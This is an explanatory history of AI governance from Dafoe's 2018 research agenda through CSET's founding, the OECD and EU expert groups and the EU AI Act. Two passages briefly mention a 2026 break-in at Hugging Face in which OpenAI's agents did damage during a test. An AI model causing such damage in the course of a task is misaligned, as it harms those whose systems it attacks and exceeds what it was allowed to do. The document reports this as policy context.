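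Dafoe thought it plausible that narrow leads are dangerous but asked whether this belief was robust, citing an economic model in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. If narrow leads are dangerous, leading laboratories should keep their methods from spreading, which Dafoe thought was arguably right where a race was likely. But secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to check that the leader is being careful.

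He then suggested six conditions that would make states more likely to cooperate on transformative AI, and judged how well AI met each.

| Cooperation is more likely if the parties ... | Dafoe's judgement of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| see a strong interest in an agreement | Could be favourable, if they come to see racing as a threat to human survival |
| otherwise trust each other | Fairly favourable between China and the West |
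| agree on what compliance would mean | Unfavourable |
| can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unfavourable, but technical research might help |
| risk little if another party cheats | Unfavourable, but technical research might help |
| have little other incentive to cheat | Unfavourable |

The conditions can work against one another. If leaders believe that AI will bring enormous power, they have more to gain from an agreement, but also from cheating on it. Verification may be the most useful condition to work on, because it makes cheating riskier without requiring anyone to change their view of AI's value.

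### Four kinds of international body

Dafoe described four models, in order of increasing power, for an outside body that might help to end a race. A standards agency would only define what counts as safe. A verification agency would also inspect, rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions, much as the World Trade Organization does in trade disputes. An enforcement agency could compel states itself. The strongest body would control the dangerous technology directly and hold a global monopoly on it, like the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed for nuclear materials in 1946.

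Dafoe thought the standards agency was feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing". He was less sure about the others, because great powers would have to give up some of their power. He listed the failure of the 1946 plan among the cases researchers should study. A strong authority could also become the totalitarian government it was meant to prevent. On this scale, the limits on AI capabilities that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 amount to shared standards with no inspector.

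Ideal governance raised the same difficulty, because Dafoe saw a tension between security and autonomy. Security might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of every project with the power to shut it down. Autonomy means freedom, continuity and national sovereignty. One possible compromise was to use cryptography to search data for signs of danger without revealing the rest of it. Another idea was to agree in advance on how to share future wealth, while nobody knew who would own it and a promise to share meant giving up little.

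Dafoe admitted that this cluster was the least developed, both in his document and in the field. Its purpose had also changed. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, a notice for an earlier talk by Dafoe at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, called the third cluster "AI governance" and asked what options were available. In the published version, Dafoe asked what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, a question that is more useful for choosing goals than for working out how to reach them.

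### The AI Now Institute's alternative

In December 2018 a research institute at New York University published *AI Now Report 2018*, which gave a very different account of what governance should do. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) started from harms that had already happened and asked who was responsible for them. American immigration officials had altered a risk-assessment program so that it recommended detention in every case. In Britain, a voice-recognition system meant to detect immigration fraud had led officials to cancel thousands of visas and deport people in error.

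Whittaker and colleagues argued that an "accountability gap" was growing between the companies that profited from AI and the people it hurt. They gave little weight to voluntary principles. They cited an experiment in which telling engineers to consider a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions. Google had promised not to build technology that violated human rights, yet it was working on a censored search engine for China. Their ten recommendations included outside audits, seats for employees on company boards, protection for whistleblowers, and an end to trade secrecy for software that governments use to make decisions about people.

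Like Whittaker and colleagues, Dafoe listed protection for whistleblowers and warned about surveillance. They disagreed more sharply about regulators. Whittaker and colleagues wanted to give more power to existing agencies in fields such as health and criminal justice. They thought a national AI safety body would lack the necessary expertise, whereas Dafoe wanted an international one.

Whittaker and colleagues had evidence that their methods worked, since lawyers had already won cases against government algorithms in several American states. They could also argue that the people in greatest danger had the least influence over which risks received attention. They criticised other statements on AI ethics for describing risks to humanity in general and overlooking those to marginalised groups, and much of Dafoe's agenda is open to the same objection. In Dafoe's favour, an agency for hospitals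 or aviation has no authority over a race between laboratories, and a catastrophe may leave no victims able to sue. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports Dafoe's side, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before anyone had deployed them in a regulated industry. The two programmes compete for money and attention, but a government could adopt both.

### How the survey forecasts have aged

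Dafoe argued that his agenda was urgent, citing a survey he had helped run. He reported that AI experts saw about a 10% chance of AI being better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two. He warned that the respondents had no known skill at forecasting.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, had written to 1,634 researchers who published at two machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability over time. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and took the average of the n curves:

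F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

The result was a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement, since 10% could mean that everyone chose 10%, or that one respondent in ten was certain and the others ruled it out. Changing the question from the automation of all tasks to the automation of all occupations also moved the 50% date from 45 years away to 122, although the two questions are logically similar.

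In a 2019 follow-up survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the 50% date was 2060, almost the same as before. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and got a 50% date of 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their 2022 survey.

A panel surveyed in April and May 2026 came close to Dafoe's figure of 25% within two decades. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20%. But this definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so the panel was more cautious than the similar figures suggest. Other forecasters expect much faster progress.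 The median participant in the AI Futures Project's 2025 exercise expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Mathematics is a clearer test, and experts there expected much slower progress than occurred. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues forecast that AI would take 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, but it took three. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, described how Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of code long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Even in 2025, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving such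 a problem by 2040 at only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

An appendix to Dafoe's agenda helps to interpret this error. If E is an important event and Y is a milestone that should signal it, a good milestone satisfies

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1

The milestone should occur when the event is near and not otherwise. If the event is AI surpassing people at every task, a famous proof is a poor milestone, because AI produced one while it still lagged behind people at much physical work. The error is a reason to think that experts' other dates may be too late, especially for work that a computer can check, but it does not show by how much.

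### China and the later agendas

Dafoe's judgement about China has aged worse. He wrote that China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship "compared to other international arms races", which is a low standard if he meant the Cold War, though he also noted the trade war and Western fears that China was extracting technology from foreign firms. The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in 2025 Anthropic reported the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. Rivals can spy on each other and still sign treaties, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in 1972 when they limited missile defences. But trust no longer looks like an advantage over earlier arms races, so an AI agreement would have to depend more on verification and on a shared fear of what would happen without one.

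Later researchers kept much of the agenda's structure. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, starts with the forms advanced AI might take, the paths to it and when it is likely to arrive, which is close to Dafoe's technical landscape. It then moves from problems to options and proposals, which is nearer to the question in his Stanford talk than to the search for an ideal. In *AI Governance*, an Oxford handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) still argued that the field should have an "expansive ambitious scope".

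GovAI's current work on company commitments and jobs continues two of the agenda's themes, verification and employment. The design of a world authority is much less prominent in its recent research. Readers of the agenda might have expected less work on employment, because Dafoe thought that questions about jobs and public opinion would matter less if AGI arrived within ten years.

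## Mid-2018 to 2019: CSET and the OECD and EU expert groups

While Dafoe was finishing his research agenda, some of his colleagues began looking for narrower questions that officials needed answered soon. Three of them joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. In the same year the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission each appointed an expert group to draft principles for AI.

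### The founding of CSET

Georgetown announced CSET on 28 February 2019 (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). Open Philanthropy funded the centre with a grant of $55 million over five years, which its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates to January 2019. Neither organisation said when planning began. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, said in mid-2019 that she had spent the past six to nine months setting up the centre (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). The work therefore probably began in the last months of 2018. Toner had heard about the job while living in Beijing.

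CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, which funds research into new technology for American intelligence services. As a government officer, he had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should guard against. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled that he usually had less data and analysis than he wanted, because time was short or he couldn't reach the right experts. He wanted CSET to supply that analysis to his former colleagues.

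Matheny also knew many of the people CSET hoped to advise. He belonged to the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, and had co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 plan for AI research. Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence and intelligence about him and concluded that they found him credible. Dewey Murdick, CSET's first director of data science, had also worked at IARPA.

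Georgetown beat several other leading universities to host the centre, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Its School of Foreign Service had well-known security scholars and many former students in government, and CSET's offices were to be next to the Capitol. Toner told Wiblin that the university's name made it easier to recruit people to an untested organisation. A university also suited CSET's second aim of training people who understood both machine learning and policy and could later work in government.

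Open Philanthropy's more specific reason for the grant was that it thought American security officials cared too much about technological superiority. It took this criticism from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig. A country with superior technology can still have an accident or frighten a rival into striking first. In his agenda, Dafoe called the second kind of danger a systemic risk. Open Philanthropy hoped better advice would make officials take both dangers seriously.

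Open Philanthropy also published its doubts that useful advice about advanced AI was possible yet, and its concern that drawing attention to AI and security might bring on harmful regulation too early. The grant depended so heavily on Matheny that Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, but Open Philanthropy awarded CSET another $38.9 million that August, on top of $8 million in January, which brought its total support for CSET to about $102 million.

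### Staff from GovAI and a different way of working

Of the people who came from GovAI, Carrick Flynn had been its founding assistant director, according to CSET's *Carrick Flynn*, and had written with Bostrom and Dafoe on policy for superintelligent AI. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral scholar at GovAI and had worked at OpenAI, according to CSET's *Remco Zwetsloot*. In 2018 he compiled a reading list on AI and international security. Toner had advised policymakers and grant-makers at Open Philanthropy before spending nine months in China as a GovAI affiliate. GovAI still listed all three as affiliates in 2020, so it shared people as well as a funder with CSET.

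Their new work was much closer to day-to-day decisions. GovAI had held back from making firm near-term recommendations, whereas CSET chose many of its topics by asking officials what they needed to know. It sometimes answered an agency's question at short notice. Toner described GovAI's work as "a little bit more global" and concerned with the bigger picture.

CSET had a data science team that collected research papers, investment records, job advertisements and CVs. Toner thought that intelligence agencies might overlook such material because anyone could read it. Analysts used it to answer practical questions, such as whether the United States had enough AI experts, which officials wanted to know. CSET set out to measure where students and researchers lived and how they moved between countries, then work out which visa rules the government could change. A busy official could adopt such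 a proposal without having to design it.

CSET also advised the government's standards agency, NIST, to build a national test bed for AI products and to develop technical standards for safety and reliability. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Toner warned, as Clark had, that AI is hard to contain. She suggested testing any policy proposal by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether it still made sense. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that few companies can make. CSET published work by Flynn on multilateral controls on semiconductor manufacturing.

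Choosing topics by answering officials' questions risked reinforcing their priorities, and Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it thought those priorities were wrong. Toner said that much of the early demand concerned competition between the United States and China. CSET could still correct mistakes within a topic, as Toner tried to do in her testimony, but it had less freedom than GovAI to say that officials were asking about the wrong thing.

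### Criticism of the funder's influence

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about organisations that Open Philanthropy supported, including CSET and the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Zwetsloot had co-founded Horizon, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that licences for advanced AI, which some in the network favoured, would protect the largest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic.

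CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, replied that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost rich companies the most, but several experts disputed this.

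CSET's record supports part of this defence. It has worked on visa rules and technical standards, ordinary policy questions that people can care about without believing in human extinction. But CSET can't show its independence just by asserting it. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor of $10 million or more. Google.org and the Musk Foundation are among those that gave between $1 million and $10 million, and Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia gave less. Staff must disclose outside interests, but outsiders can't check the register because CSET keeps it internal.

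A later criticism concerned people who moved from CSET into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, after joining the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Buchanan helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that advisers borrowed this way might serve their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

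Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it each month, so CSET's donors did not pay for his time in the White House. CSET researchers were also arguing for chip controls in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so the policy is unlikely to have begun as a favour to the company. A more persuasive criticism is that a rich donor can choose which experts have the time and standing to be hired. Critics therefore object to CSET's success in preparing people for government, which it set out to do.

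### CSET in 2026

Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, succeeding Murdick, and by August 2026 CSET's *Helen Toner* listed her as executive director. She leads about fifty people. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the directors briefly removed Altman.

CSET still does a lot of near-term defence work. *Outpaced*, for instance, examines why the American government takes so long to approve secure software for its armed forces. According to the *Letter from the Director*, CSET's analysts use the Chinese military's contracting records to anticipate what that military will do. In 2026 the data team planned to publish details of more than 2,000 advanced semiconductors.

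Some of CSET's newer work is closer to Dafoe's agenda. In 2025 it held a private workshop on AI systems that do AI research, and in January 2026 it published the points on which the experts agreed and disagreed. Toner used the attack on Hugging Face to argue in *Fortune* that AI policy had a major blind spot. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* examines what a country would gain by winning an AI race, and warns that a lead does not guarantee economic, social or military benefits. Open Philanthropy made a similar point about superiority when it founded the centre.

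### The OECD's expert group

Unlike CSET, which advised one government, the OECD could write a text for dozens, though it could not force any of them to follow it. Its Committee on Digital Economy Policy set up an expert group, known as AIGO, in May 2018 to work out what such a text should contain. The group had more than fifty members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Dubai.

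AIGO proposed principles, which government delegates on the committee turned into a draft in March 2019. Ministers adopted the Recommendation on AI on 22 May. Forty-two countries signed up, including six that were not OECD members. The Recommendation has five principles for AI systems, which cover shared benefits, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. It also has five pieces of advice for governments. In June, the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from it.

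Both company staff and AI governance researchers sat on AIGO, including Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft and Nicolas Miailhe, who had co-founded The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Evidence that Dafoe's circle was involved is harder to find. In its account of its work in 2018, GovAI mentioned much smaller events but not AIGO or the EU's group. The principle on safety is broad enough to cover the accidents that worried Dafoe, but engineers and regulators had used similar language for decades, so it is poor evidence of his influence.

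### The EU's expert group and its red lines

The European Commission chose the 52 members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) through an open call and announced them in June 2018. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, led the group. Its members included employees of Google and IBM, consumer advocates, and philosophers such as Luciano Floridi and Thomas Metzinger. Jaan Tallinn, who later helped fund GovAI, was also a member. Charlotte Stix, an AI policy researcher, coordinated the group for the Commission but was not a member.

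The group published draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments and issued the final text on 8 April 2019. It reduced ten requirements for trustworthy AI to seven:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being
- accountability

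On the day the final text appeared, Metzinger attacked the process in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He counted only four ethicists in the group. He and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando had been responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger's examples were lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people could no longer understand or control. He wrote that members from industry had pressed for a more positive document, and that the red lines had become mere "critical concerns". He called this "ethics washing", meaning a show of ethics that helps companies delay regulation, but he still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

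One answer is that voluntary guidelines were the wrong place for a ban, because only legislators can forbid something. The group's second report, in June 2019, gives this some support, since it recommended a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals. But that does not refute Metzinger's account of how the first text lost its red lines, and a clear list in April would have made it harder for legislators to ignore the other two red lines.

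The group did not publish a record of who proposed each sentence, so it is unclear how much Tallinn influenced the text. The passage most likely to reflect his circle's concerns is only a footnote about the long term. It lists artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and "transformative AI", the term that Open Philanthropy and Dafoe used, as possible future concerns, and adds that many people consider them unrealistic. Tallinn had funded research on such risks for years. But the footnote also mentions artificial consciousness, which Metzinger had long written about, so some or all of it may have come from him.

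In 2020, GovAI approached the Commission more directly by responding to its public consultation on a White Paper that proposed AI legislation. GovAI's response focused on the plans for an "ecosystem of trust" and on international cooperation.

### From principles to the EU AI Act

The OECD's definition of an AI system had a clearer effect on the law than any of these researchers' proposals. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques, which would have needed frequent updating. The European Parliament and the member states moved to the OECD's approach, which describes what a system does. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, while they were still negotiating the Act, and the final text follows the revised wording closely.

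| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Set by people | Explicit or implicit |
| How the system works | Not specified | Infers from its input how to produce an output |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same, plus content |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | The system may adapt |

These changes matter for chatbots, because a poem written by one is certainly content but not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The word "infers" helps to exclude ordinary software that only follows rules written by people. A company has no duties under the Act for a product that falls outside the definition, so wording first drafted for a voluntary text now helps to determine who must comply with the law.

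The Act also refers to the AI HLEG's seven requirements, but only as non-binding principles. It only partly adopts Metzinger's red lines. It bans harmful forms of social scoring, but places no limit on autonomous weapons because it excludes military systems. It does not ban systems that people cannot understand, but it requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.

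The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the original timetable, the Commission could fine those developers from August 2026, when most duties for high-risk systems were also due to start. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.
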